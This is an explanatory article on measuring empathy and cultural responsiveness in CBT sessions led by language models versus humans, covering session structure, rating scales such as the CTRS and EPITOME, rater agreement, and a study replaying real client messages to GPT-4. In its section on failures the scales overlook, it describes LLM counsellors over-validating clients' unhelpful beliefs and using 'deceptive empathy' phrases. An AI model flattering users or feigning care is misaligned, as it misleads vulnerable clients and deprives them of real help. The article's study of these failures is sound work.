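# Empathy and cultural responsiveness in CBT sessions led by language models and by humans: the evidence and how it is measured

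## What a CBT session requires of the person or program leading it

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that helps clients identify and test unhelpful thoughts and change their behaviour. The American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed its cognitive part in the 1960s, and therapists now use it for depression, anxiety, insomnia and many other conditions. The Beck Institute says in *About Cognitive Behavior Therapy* that more than 2,000 studies support CBT. The institute also sells CBT training, but few researchers would dispute that the evidence base is large.

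In recent years people have begun having CBT-style conversations with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Doubts about these conversations often concern empathy and the client's culture. Both are part of the ordinary steps of a CBT session rather than separate steps, so this section begins by describing those steps.

### The cognitive model

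CBT is based on the idea that people's reactions depend more on how they perceive a situation than on the situation itself. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Model* (2021), a course handout, includes bodily reactions as well as feelings and behaviour, which matters for panic. People's perceptions often take the form of "automatic thoughts", words or images that come up on their own and that a distressed person rarely checks.

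Samir, an invented client, has a six-week-old daughter and has started having panic attacks. On Tuesday his heart began to pound in the car park at work. He thought, "I'm falling apart, and they're all depending on me." He felt terror and then shame. He drove home, told his wife he had a migraine, and has parked on the street ever since. The episode consists of an event, a thought, feelings and behaviour. The behaviour keeps the problem going, because Samir left before he could find out whether the pounding would pass by itself.

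*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) describes a real client in a similar position and gives the usual order of work in a single CBT session. The counsellor identifies the triggering event, asks about the thoughts, feelings and behaviours that went with it, and then turns to cognitive reappraisal, or reframing, in which the client challenges the thought and looks for a fairer one.

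### A session from agenda to feedback

A therapist who sees a client every week adds to that core. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective* on CBT for depression describes a typical session, which opens with a brief mood check, a link back to the previous session, an agenda and a review of homework. The therapist and client then discuss the agenda items, and the session ends with new homework and a final summary.

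Setting the agenda is the first test of whether the therapist and client are working together. In the Beck Institute's *Role Play Transcript Abe Therapy Session 2* (2022), the client wants to get his apartment in order but doesn't know where to start. The therapist, Dr. Beck, suggests they could work that out together, and only then adds topics of her own, "if that's okay." In *CTRS-R and CBT Checklist*, a guide for session raters, Miller (2022) reserves extra credit for therapists who go beyond the routine items and make sure that everything important to the client is put on the agenda and prioritized.

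Samir's session could go wrong early if whoever leads it misjudges which problem to prioritise. Asked what he wants to work on, he says the panic attacks, then quickly adds that he is hardly sleeping, that there's the baby, and that his dad keeps asking about his promotion. A counsellor could acknowledge all four and offer some advice on sleep, and Samir might well find that kind. But his father's questions may be what connects the other problems, and the counsellor would have to ask him to find out.

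So the counsellor asks when the attacks started, and Samir says it was the week the baby came home. The counsellor then asks who "they", the people depending on him, are. Samir says that in his family a man provides, and that his father never missed a day's work. His answer brings culture into the session, though the counsellor only asked an ordinary question about an ordinary thought.

What Samir leaves out also matters. The American psychologist Christine Padesky has long taught therapists to listen for what clients don't mention. *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019), an address looking back over 25 years of her teaching, gives the example of a client who is sure he looked weird at a party but never mentions anyone else's reaction, so the therapist asks what other people said. Padesky now also listens for what the established model of the client's problem predicts. For panic,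 the model usually predicts a frightening interpretation of a bodily sensation, and Samir hasn't said what he thought the pounding meant. If he thought his heart was failing, the counsellor should find out whether he has seen a doctor. Samir also hasn't said that anyone in his family thinks he is letting them down, or that any of them knows about the attacks.

Then comes guided discovery: questioning that helps clients reach their own conclusions instead of being told them. Padesky's complaint in 1993 was that many therapists used Socratic questions to change clients' minds, when the purpose should be to help them find something out. She set out four stages:

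- questions that gather information
- empathic listening
- summaries
- questions that ask the client to set the new information against the old belief

In one of her examples, a depressed man called Stuart says he is a complete failure. One therapist reminds him of his successes. Another helps him work out that he wants to talk and laugh with his children more, and he agrees to try.

A counsellor using guided discovery would ask Samir what he has done for his daughter in the past six weeks, write the answers down with him, and ask how the list fits with "I'm falling apart", rather than tell him that panic attacks are harmless and that he is obviously a good father. Padesky advises writing such summaries in the client's exact words. This also matters culturally in Samir's case, because a summary that replaces "provide" with "financial pressure" leaves out the part about being a man his father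 would recognise.

Padesky describes an experiment by Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018) in which lay observers watched a ten-minute video of a therapist with a client who had panic disorder. The therapist either presented information or drew it out of the client through Socratic questioning. Observers preferred the second version and rated that therapist higher on empathy and alliance. The observers were not patients, but the result suggests that people judge a therapist's empathy partly by how the therapist asks questions. Padesky also cites a study of depression in which Socratic questioning predicted improvement from one session to the next, even after the researchers controlled for clients' ratings of the alliance. However, Overholser and Beale (2023), in *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery*, call the research scant and find none on how patients fare by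 the end of treatment. Socratic questioning is also among the hardest CBT skills for therapists to learn, according to Padesky, so it would be unsurprising if a novice of any kind did it poorly.

During reframing, Samir looks for a fairer thought, and a counsellor can fail him in two opposite ways. The first is to treat his family's expectation as outdated and label it the thinking error, when Samir may hold that value dearly. The second is over-validation, or agreeing with an unhelpful belief that a therapist would examine, such as by telling him that everyone is relying on him and he has to stay strong. The counsellor can avoid both by asking only whether a panic attack in a car park shows that he has stopped providing. Samir might settle on a thought like "I was frightened and I still went to work on Wednesday."

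Clients continue this work outside the session through homework, which many therapists now call an action plan. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* explains that clients need to practise new skills in the situations that trouble them so that what they learn carries over to daily life. Samir might go back to the car park, write down what he expects to happen, and stay until he sees what does happen. He might also tell his wife about the attacks. Telling his father could have more serious consequences for him than the counsellor realises, and Samir is the one who knows what they would be. Before clients leave, Padesky has them imagine doing the task so that they notice obstacles in advance. She then asks how they would like to handle the obstacles and waits for their answer.

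The session ends with feedback from the client. Beck (2021), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a standard textbook, warns that new clients don't know a therapist will want feedback, so the therapist has to teach them to give it. It would be awkward but very useful for the counsellor to hear Samir say, when asked, that the part about his dad bothered him because it sounded as though the counsellor thought his dad was the problem.

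### What counts as empathy

Researchers use the word "empathy" for several things that can occur separately. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard separated them into three phases in *The empathy cycle* (1981) and *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993). The listener takes in the other person's experience and resonates with it, then shows this in words or otherwise, and then the other person registers being understood. Each phase can happen without the next. Samir's counsellor may sense his shame but say nothing because Samir is talking fast. Or the counsellor may name the shame, and Samir may take this as pity.

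Most studies measure expressed and perceived empathy, which correspond roughly to the second and third phases. Expressed empathy is the understanding and warmth that an observer can find in the therapist's words. Perceived empathy is how understood the client, or a reader in the client's place, reports feeling. Barrett-Lennard expected scores from different phases to agree only loosely. In the research he cites, judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated weakly with clients' ratings, and sometimes not at all. Observers could therefore prefer the human while clients prefer the machine, without either group being mistaken.

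The first phase is hard to establish for a program, since nobody can show that it has any inner resonance to express. Barrett-Lennard's definition of empathy excludes even a human listener who merely mirrors the other person's words in a concerned manner, and it would probably exclude an LLM's replies too. Researchers can still ask whether observers find warmth in the text and whether clients feel understood. Iftikhar and colleagues use the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases in a program's replies, such as "I understand", that imply human care that is not there.

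They also distinguish empathy in a single message from relational empathy, which builds up over a whole session. A human counsellor's "oh wow" means little in writing. Its value comes from when it is said, and from what the counsellor remembers and returns to twenty minutes later. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, similarly treat empathy as a sequence in which the client offers an opening, the therapist offers an understanding, and the client confirms or corrects it. Samir's objection about his father is a correction of this kind, and how the counsellor responds to it is as much a part of empathy as anything said before.

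Their meta-analysis gives some support to the distinction. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, they found almost no relation between the presence of empathic reflections (statements meant to convey understanding) and any measure of effectiveness. Earlier reviews had found a moderate correlation, about 0.28, between empathy as a quality of the relationship and outcome. Much of the research on reflections comes from motivational interviewing for substance misuse, not from CBT, and none of the quantitative studies measured how skilfully therapists delivered them. Still, counting empathic reflections in a transcript seems a poor way to judge whether a session helped.

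Empathy contributes to the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Flückiger (2018), drawing on more than 300 studies, reports that a stronger alliance is associated with better outcomes, both in internet-mediated therapy and face to face. This is a correlation, and clients who are already improving may think better of their therapists as a result. Warmth alone does not make an alliance, since Samir could like his counsellor very much and still not know why he is supposed to go back to the car park.

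### Responding to culture and planning for it

Cultural adaptation means changing treatment materials to suit a cultural group before treatment begins. For example, the protocol for *Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Local Wisdom and Web-Based Counseling*, a programme for college girls with anxiety and gut disorders, includes cultural values and "local wisdom" in the sessions on negative thought patterns.

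Cultural responsiveness means noticing and using a client's culture, religion and values as they come up in the session. The Beck Institute combines it with cultural adaptation in a single tenet, under which CBT is "culturally adapted" and also tailored to the individual. The two support each other in good practice, but a counsellor can do one without the other. A counsellor with a well-adapted manual might assume that Samir shares his family's view of fathers when he has privately questioned it for years, while one with no special materials might ask him what "provide" means and understand him much better. A developer can adapt an LLM beforehand, through its instructions or training data, but responsiveness depends on how the model handles what a client says in the session, such as a passing remark about his father.

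### Which program, and which human

"LLM-led" covers systems that share little beyond the underlying technology. The simplest is a general chatbot that a user asks for help. A prompted model has standing instructions for running a CBT session. A purpose-built system adds training on therapeutic material, safety checks, or staff who monitor the conversations. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) describes prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) as the two main ways to tailor a model. It also places clinical uses on a scale from assistive, where the program handles small jobs for a therapist, through collaborative, where a human reviews or monitors its work, to fully autonomous.

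Older therapy chatbots mostly fall outside this discussion. Stade and colleagues classed Woebot and Tessa as rule-based, meaning that people wrote the content and fixed rules or decision trees selected the reply. Results for such programs, good or bad, are weak evidence of how an LLM would perform. The age of an LLM also matters, because models have changed a great deal since that paper, which dates from the period of GPT-4. Stade and colleagues then thought it an open question whether a model could keep up Socratic questioning from turn to turn.

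The people who lead sessions vary just as much. A licensed therapist has years of training and supervised practice, and a trainee has some of that. A peer counsellor is a trained layperson without a clinical licence. On Cheeseburger Therapy, the text-based platform that Iftikhar and colleagues studied, peer counsellors train for 25 to 40 hours.

Any gap between human and machine is therefore a gap between a particular program and a particular kind of person. A purpose-built system may outscore volunteers and still fall well short of an experienced therapist, while a general chatbot that does worse than a specialist may do no worse than the peer Samir would actually have reached on a weeknight. The comparison with a peer matters because the United States has about thirty psychologists for every 100,000 people, according to a figure cited by Iftikhar and colleagues. Testing whether a program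 could replace a therapist requires a different comparator from testing whether it could stand in for a volunteer.

### One reply, one session, a course of treatment

Studies also differ in how much of the therapy they examine, the smallest unit being a single reply. A researcher could show raters Samir's opening message with two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and ask which is more empathic. This tests whether an answer reads as warm and sensible, but not whether the counsellor would have asked about his father, because that question might reasonably come three turns later.

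A whole session, often about an hour, also involves pacing, guided discovery and the handling of a correction. It is the smallest unit in which relational empathy can appear, and the one for which observers' ratings of CBT competence make most sense. It does not show what happens in the following week. A full course for depression in *The Ghent Psychotherapy Study (GPS)* lasts 16 to 20 sessions, with an action plan after most of them. Over a course that long, a researcher can learn whether Samir went back to the car park, whether he told his wife, and whether the attacks stopped.

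## Rating scales for therapist competence and empathy

To score a whole CBT session, researchers usually have trained observers fill in the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which many papers call the Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS). According to *A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy* (Muse and McManus, 2013), Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote it for cognitive therapy of depression, and other researchers have since used it for psychosis, social phobia and generalised anxiety. Two later versions have similar names. The CTS-R is a British revision from 2001, and the CTRS-R in Miller's guide is the Beck Institute's revision from 2022.

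### The eleven items

A rater gives each of 11 items a score from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 66. The form in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) has a description, or anchor, for each even-numbered score. Raters use the odd numbers for sessions that fall between two descriptions. This is a condensed version of the anchors:

| Item | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
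| 1. Agenda | None | Vague or incomplete | Agreed with the client, with specific problems | Also fits the time, sets priorities, and the therapist follows it |
| 2. Feedback | Therapist seeks none | Too few questions to know whether the client follows and is content | Enough questions to know both | Especially skilled at drawing out and answering reactions, spoken or not |
| 3. Understanding | Misses what the client plainly says | Reflects the plain words, misses subtler signals | Generally grasps the client's inner reality | Grasps it thoroughly and shows this in words and manner |
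| 4. Interpersonal effectiveness | Hostile, demeaning or otherwise harmful | Harmless, but at times impatient, aloof or insincere | Satisfactory warmth, genuineness and professionalism | The best level of each for this client |
| 5. Collaboration | No attempt | Trouble building rapport or finding a problem the client cares about | Joint work on a problem both think important | Client takes as active a part as possible |
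| 6. Pacing | Aimless | Some direction, but too slow, fast, loose or rigid | Reasonably efficient | Efficient, with tactful limits on side issues |
| 7. Guided discovery | Lectures or cross-examines | Leans on persuasion, though supportively | Mostly uses questions to open new perspectives | Client reaches own conclusions |
| 8. Key cognitions or behaviours | Elicits none | Elicits some, but finds no useful focus | Relevant focus, though not the most central | Focus on the most relevant and promising ones |
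| 9. Strategy for change | No CBT techniques | Techniques without a clear or promising plan | Coherent plan with reasonable promise | Consistent, very promising plan |
| 10. Application of techniques | None | Significant flaws | Moderate skill | Great skill and resourcefulness |
| 11. Homework | None | Unsuitable, unexplained or not reviewed | Standard and relevant | Tailored to the client |

Items 1 to 6 form the subscale for general therapeutic skills, worth 36 points. Items 7 to 11 cover CBT-specific skills and are worth 30.

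Samir's session shows how the anchors work. A counsellor who sums up "a man provides" as "financial pressure" has understood the plain meaning but missed what it implies, which is roughly a 2 on Understanding. If the counsellor then spends twenty minutes on household budgeting, the score for key cognitions should also drop, because the counsellor is focusing on the wrong problem. The score for strategy might not drop if the rater thinks the plan is coherent.

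Raters score strategy and technique without regard to whether the client changed, so a counsellor could earn 6 on both even if Samir leaves with the same beliefs he arrived with. Raters also allow for how difficult the client seems. This is sensible for human clients, but it requires an extra judgement when a language model plays the client, since raters ought to expect more of a counsellor whose simulated client is very agreeable.

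The scale is also dated. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the word "exposure" does not appear in the scale's manual. Exposure means deliberately facing a feared situation, which is much of what Samir would be doing if he went back to the car park. A rater can still credit exposure under technique and homework.

### How much of the score is empathy

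Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness are the Cognitive Therapy Scale items closest to empathy. For Understanding, raters judge "how well the therapist can step into the patient's world" and how well the therapist conveys this to the patient (Young and Beck, 1980, *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*). For Interpersonal Effectiveness, they look for warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism. Young and Beck add that an experienced therapist "does not seem to be playing the role of a therapist". This standard is awkward to apply to an LLM counsellor, which is usually instructed to play that role.

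Both items concern expressed empathy, and together they account for 12 of the 66 possible points. A counsellor who scores 1 on each, which is very poor, can still reach the usual threshold of 40 by averaging about 4.2 on the other nine items. Few human therapists would have such a lopsided profile, because someone who misses what the client means will usually choose the wrong thoughts to work on too. But a fluent program that sets agendas, explains techniques and assigns homework well could come closer to it, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell that its empathy was poor.

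Data from human therapists suggest that these two items also contribute little to differences in total scores. Goldberg and colleagues analysed 1,264 sessions from 413 community therapists in a CBT training programme. Interpersonal Effectiveness had the highest average of the 11 items, at 3.96, and Understanding averaged 3.24. Scores on both varied little, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 0.91, compared with 1.72 for Agenda. Most of these therapists were at least adequately warm, and they differed far more in how they structured sessions.

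The subscale for general therapeutic skills doesn't isolate empathy either. Muse and McManus report that early research did not support the division into two subscales. Goldberg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that scores within a therapist's caseload fell into three clusters:

- structure, made up of agenda, feedback, pacing and homework
- CBT technique, made up of items 7 to 10
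- the relationship, made up of understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration

Half of the 36 points for general therapeutic skills come from agenda, feedback and pacing, which a well-prompted program can handle by following a template. If a study reports only the subscale total for an LLM, readers can't tell whether raters found the LLM warm or just orderly. Scores for the individual items are much more useful.

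Young and Beck call the halo effect the most serious problem they saw in raters, who tend to mark every item up when they like the therapist and down when they dislike the session. Scores on the 11 items do rise and fall together closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.94 in Goldberg and colleagues' sample). Good therapists may be good at most of the skills rated, but a halo effect would produce the same figure.

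### No item for culture

None of the 11 items covers culture, religion or values. The six other observer scales for CBT that Muse and McManus list have no items on these topics either.

A cultural mistake can still lower a CTRS score indirectly. In their notes on Understanding, Young and Beck describe an ineffective therapist who projects personal or conventional attitudes onto the patient. A counsellor who tells Samir that his father's expectations are old-fashioned would fit that description, and could also lose points under collaboration, key cognitions or homework. However, a rater who shares the counsellor's assumptions about fathers may not notice the mistake. The scale also has no separate item for recording a cultural mistake or a skilful response to Samir's remark, so only the general scores can reflect either one. Researchers who care about cultural responsiveness need another instrument,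 or at least written comments.

### Where the threshold of 40 comes from

Trials and training courses usually treat a score of 40 as the mark of competence. Muse and McManus, who call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary", trace it to work by the psychologist Brian Shaw and colleagues, who subtracted one standard deviation from the average score of a group of CBT therapists. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in six of those therapists would have scored below 40. The calculation did not use data on whether clients got better, so it does not show whether higher scores go with better recovery.

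Researchers also use the cut-off inconsistently. Muse and McManus describe the convention as a score above 39, while *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial of CBT training for Australian social workers, gives the threshold as 39. That one-point difference hardly matters. Keeping the same cut-off for versions of the scale with more items causes a bigger distortion, because a score of 40 requires an average of 3.6 per item on the 11-item form but only 3.1 on a 13-item version.

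Ordinary clinicians often score below the competence threshold. Therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' sample averaged about 20 before training and 38.8 at the six-month follow-up. An LLM counsellor that averaged 37 would miss the threshold but score close to these trained community therapists. A "below competence" rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the same raters also score human therapists.

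### Measuring how far raters agree

A gap of a few points between two counsellors is weak evidence of a real difference if two raters would differ by more than that on the same session. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which runs from about 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. One of its several forms, ICC(2,1), suits studies in which the same raters score every session and the researcher wants to generalise to other raters. It estimates how reliable a single rater's score is, and it falls when raters give different scores, even if they rank the sessions in the same order.

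With *n* sessions and *k* raters, the formula is:

ICC(2,1) = (S − E) / (S + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n)

S measures how much the sessions differ from one another, R how much some raters are stricter than others, and E the disagreement left over. All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance. Suppose two raters score four sessions:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Average |
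|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 30 | 38 | 40 | 48 | 39 |
| Rater B | 38 | 40 | 50 | 52 | 45 |

The overall average is 42, and the squared distances of all eight scores from it add up to 384.

1. The session averages are 34, 39, 45 and 50. Their squared distances from 42 sum to 146. Multiplying by the two raters gives 292, and dividing by *n* − 1 = 3 gives S = 97.33.
2. The raters' averages are each 3 points from 42, so their squared distances sum to 18. Multiplying by the four sessions gives 72, and dividing by *k* − 1 = 1 leaves R = 72.
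3. The remainder is 384 − 292 − 72 = 20. Dividing by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) = 3 gives E = 6.67.

The ICC is then 90.67 / 136.67, or 0.66. An ordinary correlation between the two raters would be 0.87, because it ignores that rater B scores six points higher on average. This difference means session 2 passes with rater B but fails with rater A.

Readers should also check whether a published figure describes one rater or an average of several, since averaging cancels some of the error. In the example, the ICC for the average of the two raters is 0.80. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* reports 0.76 for a single rater and 0.90 for averaged scores on a four-item form of the CTS-R.

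The labels for these numbers also vary. Under the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's bands, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Terry Koo and Mae Li proposed stricter bands in 2016, under which an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. The 0.66 above is therefore "good" under Cicchetti's bands but only "moderate" under Koo and Li's.

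The ICC depends partly on how much the sessions differ, so a low value doesn't always mean the raters were careless. If we keep only sessions 2 and 3 from the example, the raters are still six points apart on average, but the ICC falls to 0.28. Ratings of an LLM counsellor may therefore have a low ICC simply because its sessions are very similar.

### What human raters achieve on the CTRS

Muse and McManus found that published ICCs for agreement between raters ranged from 0.01 to 0.94 for total scores and from 0.27 to 0.56 for single items. Some studies reported ordinary correlations instead. In one of them, *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy* (Dobson, Shaw and Vallis, 1985), four experienced raters scored 21 videotaped sessions. These correlations tend to be higher (0.82 to 0.94 in the three studies that Muse and McManus group together), but they would not reveal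 that one rater was consistently lenient. Many studies that use the scale don't report agreement at all, according to *The quality of research exploring in-session measures of CBT competence* (2021).

Much of the variation in agreement between raters seems to depend on whether they have practised together. Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, cite a review of 20 studies of the CTS and its variants with a median ICC of 0.65. They also describe a depression trial in which raters on the research team reached 0.94, but only 0.47 when an outside expert was included. All of those raters were highly experienced in CBT. The team had presumably learned to agree with one another, which does not show that their ratings were accurate.

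Roth and colleagues then tested for themselves how closely raters agree when using the CTS-R. Six clinical psychologists, all tutors on the same CBT course and practised in using the scale, independently scored 25 recordings of about 50 minutes each. The ICC was 0.42, rising to 0.52 without the rater who agreed least with the rest. The ICC for a new scale of generic skills, such as building an alliance and responding to emotion, was only 0.27, though the raters had little training on that scale.

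Because the raters had to explain their scores, Roth and colleagues could see where they disagreed. Some averaged a therapist's good and bad moments, while others scored the best or the worst. When a therapist set up a technique well but applied it to a minor issue, some raters gave credit for the setup and others marked the therapist down for the choice of issue. Sometimes a single rater noticed an important theme that the others had missed. Similarly, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, found that cognitive therapy experts who disagreed with the consensus about particular therapist behaviours also gave more discrepant competence scores.

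The items on relational skill, which people most want to compare, are among those raters agree on least. Young and Beck warned in the manual that Understanding was among the hardest items to agree on and that agreement on Interpersonal Effectiveness was "less than ideal". A comparison of human and LLM sessions also found low agreement on interpersonal skill.

The standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of (1 − ICC), estimates how imprecise a single rater's score is. With the standard deviation of 11.1 from Goldberg and colleagues and the median ICC of 0.65, it is about 6.6 points. If one rater gives a session 40, its average score across many raters could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 53. This range is approximate because the two figures come from different samples. It is consistent with a result that Muse and McManus cite for the CTS-R,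 in which the margins of error for more than 90% of trainees' scores overlapped the pass mark.

Raters can often agree on whether a session passes even when their scores differ, provided most sessions score well above or below the pass mark. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, training consultants who all scored the same 15 sessions had an ICC of 0.61, but they agreed on whether the session reached the pass mark of 40 in 93% of sessions.

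Comparisons between groups are also more reliable than individual scores. Random errors average out over many sessions, and a rater who is strict with everyone doesn't bias the comparison if the same rater scores both the humans and the LLM. But a rater's preference for one style, such as a liking or dislike for polished paragraphs, will bias the comparison however many sessions there are.

### Rating text with a scale made for recordings

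The CTRS form has a tick-box for transcripts alongside video, audio and live observation, so it allows for rating from text. But some of its anchors are harder to apply to text. A 6 on Feedback requires skill with non-verbal reactions, and the anchor for a 6 on Understanding gives the therapist's sympathetic tone as an example. For Interpersonal Effectiveness, Young and Beck mention tone of voice and eye contact as ways of showing warmth. Miller goes further and reserves the top mark on Understanding for therapists who show it through words, expressions, gestures, tone and body language throughout the session. Read literally, this standard rules out a top mark for any human or machine that counsels by text.

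Raters working from a transcript also lose information about the client. Young and Beck give the example of a patient who doesn't recognise his own anger but reveals it in his voice when he mentions a certain person. When Samir says "my father never missed a day's work", a listener might learn more from his flat tone than from the words. A transcript also omits silences and interruptions unless someone has marked them, and these are much of what a rater would use to judge pacing.

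How unfair a transcript-based rating is to a human therapist depends on whether the therapist spoke or typed. If the therapist spoke and the LLM wrote, the transcript loses some of the therapist's warmth but almost none of the LLM's. If both typed, as on the platform that Iftikhar and colleagues studied, the rater reads much the same words as the client did, so the comparison is fairer. But each rater must then decide what a score of 6 means when there is no voice to judge. Some may give no more than a 4 or 5, while others may treat punctuation, small talk or a well-timed short reply as equivalent to tone.

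The reliability figures don't show how well the CTRS works on text, because Muse and McManus restricted their review to face-to-face therapy with individuals and excluded online CBT. A study that applies the CTRS to text should report agreement among its own raters for each item and explain how they handled the anchors that refer to voice and gesture. Those anchors are also ambiguous for any LLM judge that scores transcripts with the CTRS.

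### Other scales, and who fills them in

Researchers have several alternatives. They differ most in whose opinion they record.

| Instrument | Who rates | What they rate | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-R | Trained observer | CBT competence in one session | 12 items, 0 to 6 |
| Therapist Empathy Scale | Trained observer | Expressed empathy in one session | 9 items, 1 to 7 |
| Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory | Usually the client; also a therapist form | Empathy and other qualities of the relationship | 64 items, −3 to +3, in the standard form |
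| Working Alliance Inventory | Client, therapist or observer | Bond, goals and tasks | 36 items, 1 to 7; 12-item short forms |
| EPITOME | Trained coder or a classifier | Empathy in one written reply | 3 categories, 0 to 2 |

The CTS-R, the British revision of the CTRS, combines adherence, or whether the therapist did what CBT calls for, with skill in doing it. *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001) defines a score of 0 on an item as no adherence to that aspect of CBT and 6 as adherence with very high skill. The revision merged several relational items, so it has no separate item for Understanding. Interpersonal Effectiveness is worth 6 of 72 points, or 8%, while the two empathy items on the CTRS make up 18% of its total. A new item for helping the client express emotion partly makes up for this.

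The usual pass mark is 36, an average of 3 per item. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* describes a score of 3 as minimally acceptable competence with some problems remaining. The CTRS requires a higher average, 3.6, but the two scales' anchors differ, so reaching competence on one is not equivalent to reaching it on the other.

The **Therapist Empathy Scale** is a closer fit for anyone interested mainly in expressed empathy. Observers listen to a session and rate qualities such as concern, warmth, acceptance and attunement to the client's inner world. Its nine items on empathy can show distinctions that two items cannot, such as between a counsellor who follows Samir's reasoning and one who also notices his shame. But the scale depends on sound even more than the CTRS does, since one item rates how expressive the therapist's voice is. A researcher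 with only text must drop or reinterpret that item.

In the **Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory**, clients rate how far they agree with statements about the therapist's empathic understanding, regard, how unconditional that regard is, and congruence (roughly, genuineness). The empathy part measures perceived empathy, so it requires a client. When researchers feed a past client's messages to a new counsellor, no client has received the new replies, and someone who reads the transcript can only imagine how the client would have felt.

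The **Working Alliance Inventory** scores bond, goals and tasks separately, which helps distinguish friendliness from shared purpose. Some items assume a relationship between two people, and it is unclear what users mean when they say that a program likes or respects them.

Ashish Sharma and colleagues published **EPITOME** in 2020 to code empathy in replies on online support forums. It is the only one of these instruments first developed for text. Coders rate three things as absent, weak or strong. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, such as "That sounds frightening." Interpretations show understanding of what the person feels or has been through. Explorations ask about something the person hasn't said. "What did you think the pounding meant?" would count as a strong exploration and "What happened?" as a weak one. Sharma's team also trained a classifier to apply the codes automatically,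 which makes it practical to code thousands of replies. Because EPITOME rates one reply at a time, it can't capture relational empathy.

### Failures the scales overlook

These instruments were designed for human helpers. Their anchors describe the typical faults of human counsellors well, including coldness, lecturing, poor structure and missing the point. LLM counsellors can go wrong in other ways.

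Over-validation is the clearest example of a fault these scales can miss. If the counsellor sympathises with Samir's exhaustion and agrees that he has to stay strong, an EPITOME coder would find warmth and an interpretation. Samir might report on the Barrett-Lennard inventory that he felt thoroughly understood, and might also rate the bond highly. The low anchors for Guided Discovery on the CTRS describe a therapist who argues too much, not one who agrees too readily. An alert CTRS rater could take points off for strategy because the counsellor hasn't addressed the unhelpful belief, and Young and Beck do say that therapists must stay objective about the patient's problems. But no anchor describes over-validation, and it may well raise the score on the pure empathy scales.

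Very long replies are a similar problem. Iftikhar and colleagues argue that they let the LLM dominate the session and weaken collaboration. A rater has some grounds for marking this down, because Young and Beck's notes warn against belabouring a point and treat knowing when to listen as part of collaboration, but no item limits how much the therapist says. Most raters would find it odd if a therapist spoke for four minutes without pause, but they can mistake four paragraphs on a screen for thoroughness. In EPITOME, a longer reply has more room for all three kinds of empathy.

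The rating instructions don't cover how to judge genuineness when the counsellor is a program. Genuineness is part of Interpersonal Effectiveness and, as congruence, one of the four parts of the Barrett-Lennard inventory. A rater who knows that the counsellor is a program might give "I'm so sorry you went through that" a low mark as deceptive empathy, and one who doesn't know might give it a high mark, without either misreading the instructions.

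A rater who reads a single transcript cannot see whether a program repeats itself across sessions. It may open with the same sympathetic sentence for a widow and for a student who failed an exam, and each session could still earn a respectable score. Researchers can check for this by counting repeated phrases across sessions. They can check for long-windedness by counting the words per reply and the counsellor's share of all the words. Over-validation is harder to count, because someone with clinical judgement first has to decide which of the client's beliefs needed questioning.

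## Sessions reconstructed from real client messages

Iftikhar and colleagues ran into most of these measurement problems when they compared whole human-led and LLM-led CBT sessions. They posted the study as a preprint in 2024, revised it, and published it in October 2026. The scores changed between the two preprints, and the published paper includes no scores. The human counsellors were peer counsellors from Cheeseburger Therapy, not licensed therapists, and the LLM was a version of GPT-4 that is now several years old.

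### Building the LLM counsellor

The researchers spent 18 months observing seven peer counsellors who were trying to get LLMs to do peer counselling. The counsellors held 110 self-counselling sessions, in which they brought problems from their own lives to a model and watched for when it drifted from CBT or stopped helping. They compared notes in 60 focus groups and revised the prompt as they went. A licensed therapist also took part in the testing.

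The platform's team based the prompt on the manual it uses to train human counsellors, which combines CBT with Nonviolent Communication, a method of talking about feelings and needs without blame. The prompt set out the usual steps of a single CBT session, ending with reframing. The model and the human counsellors both worked by text. Using the same manual for both rules out the objection that the humans had simply learned a better version of CBT.

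### Replaying a real client

The researchers started from 27 human sessions that clients had agreed to make public. These lasted an hour and forty minutes on average, and the longest took more than four hours. They produced an LLM version of each one as follows:

1. Two of the researchers read and annotated the original session, so that they knew what the client had meant.
2. They removed the counsellor's messages and gave GPT-4 the client's messages as input, so that its replies took the place of the human's.
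3. They lightly edited some client messages to keep the dialogue coherent.
4. Where GPT-4 misread the client, they corrected the misreading.
5. Where the client had elaborated only because the human counsellor probed, and GPT-4 had not probed, they left the elaboration out.

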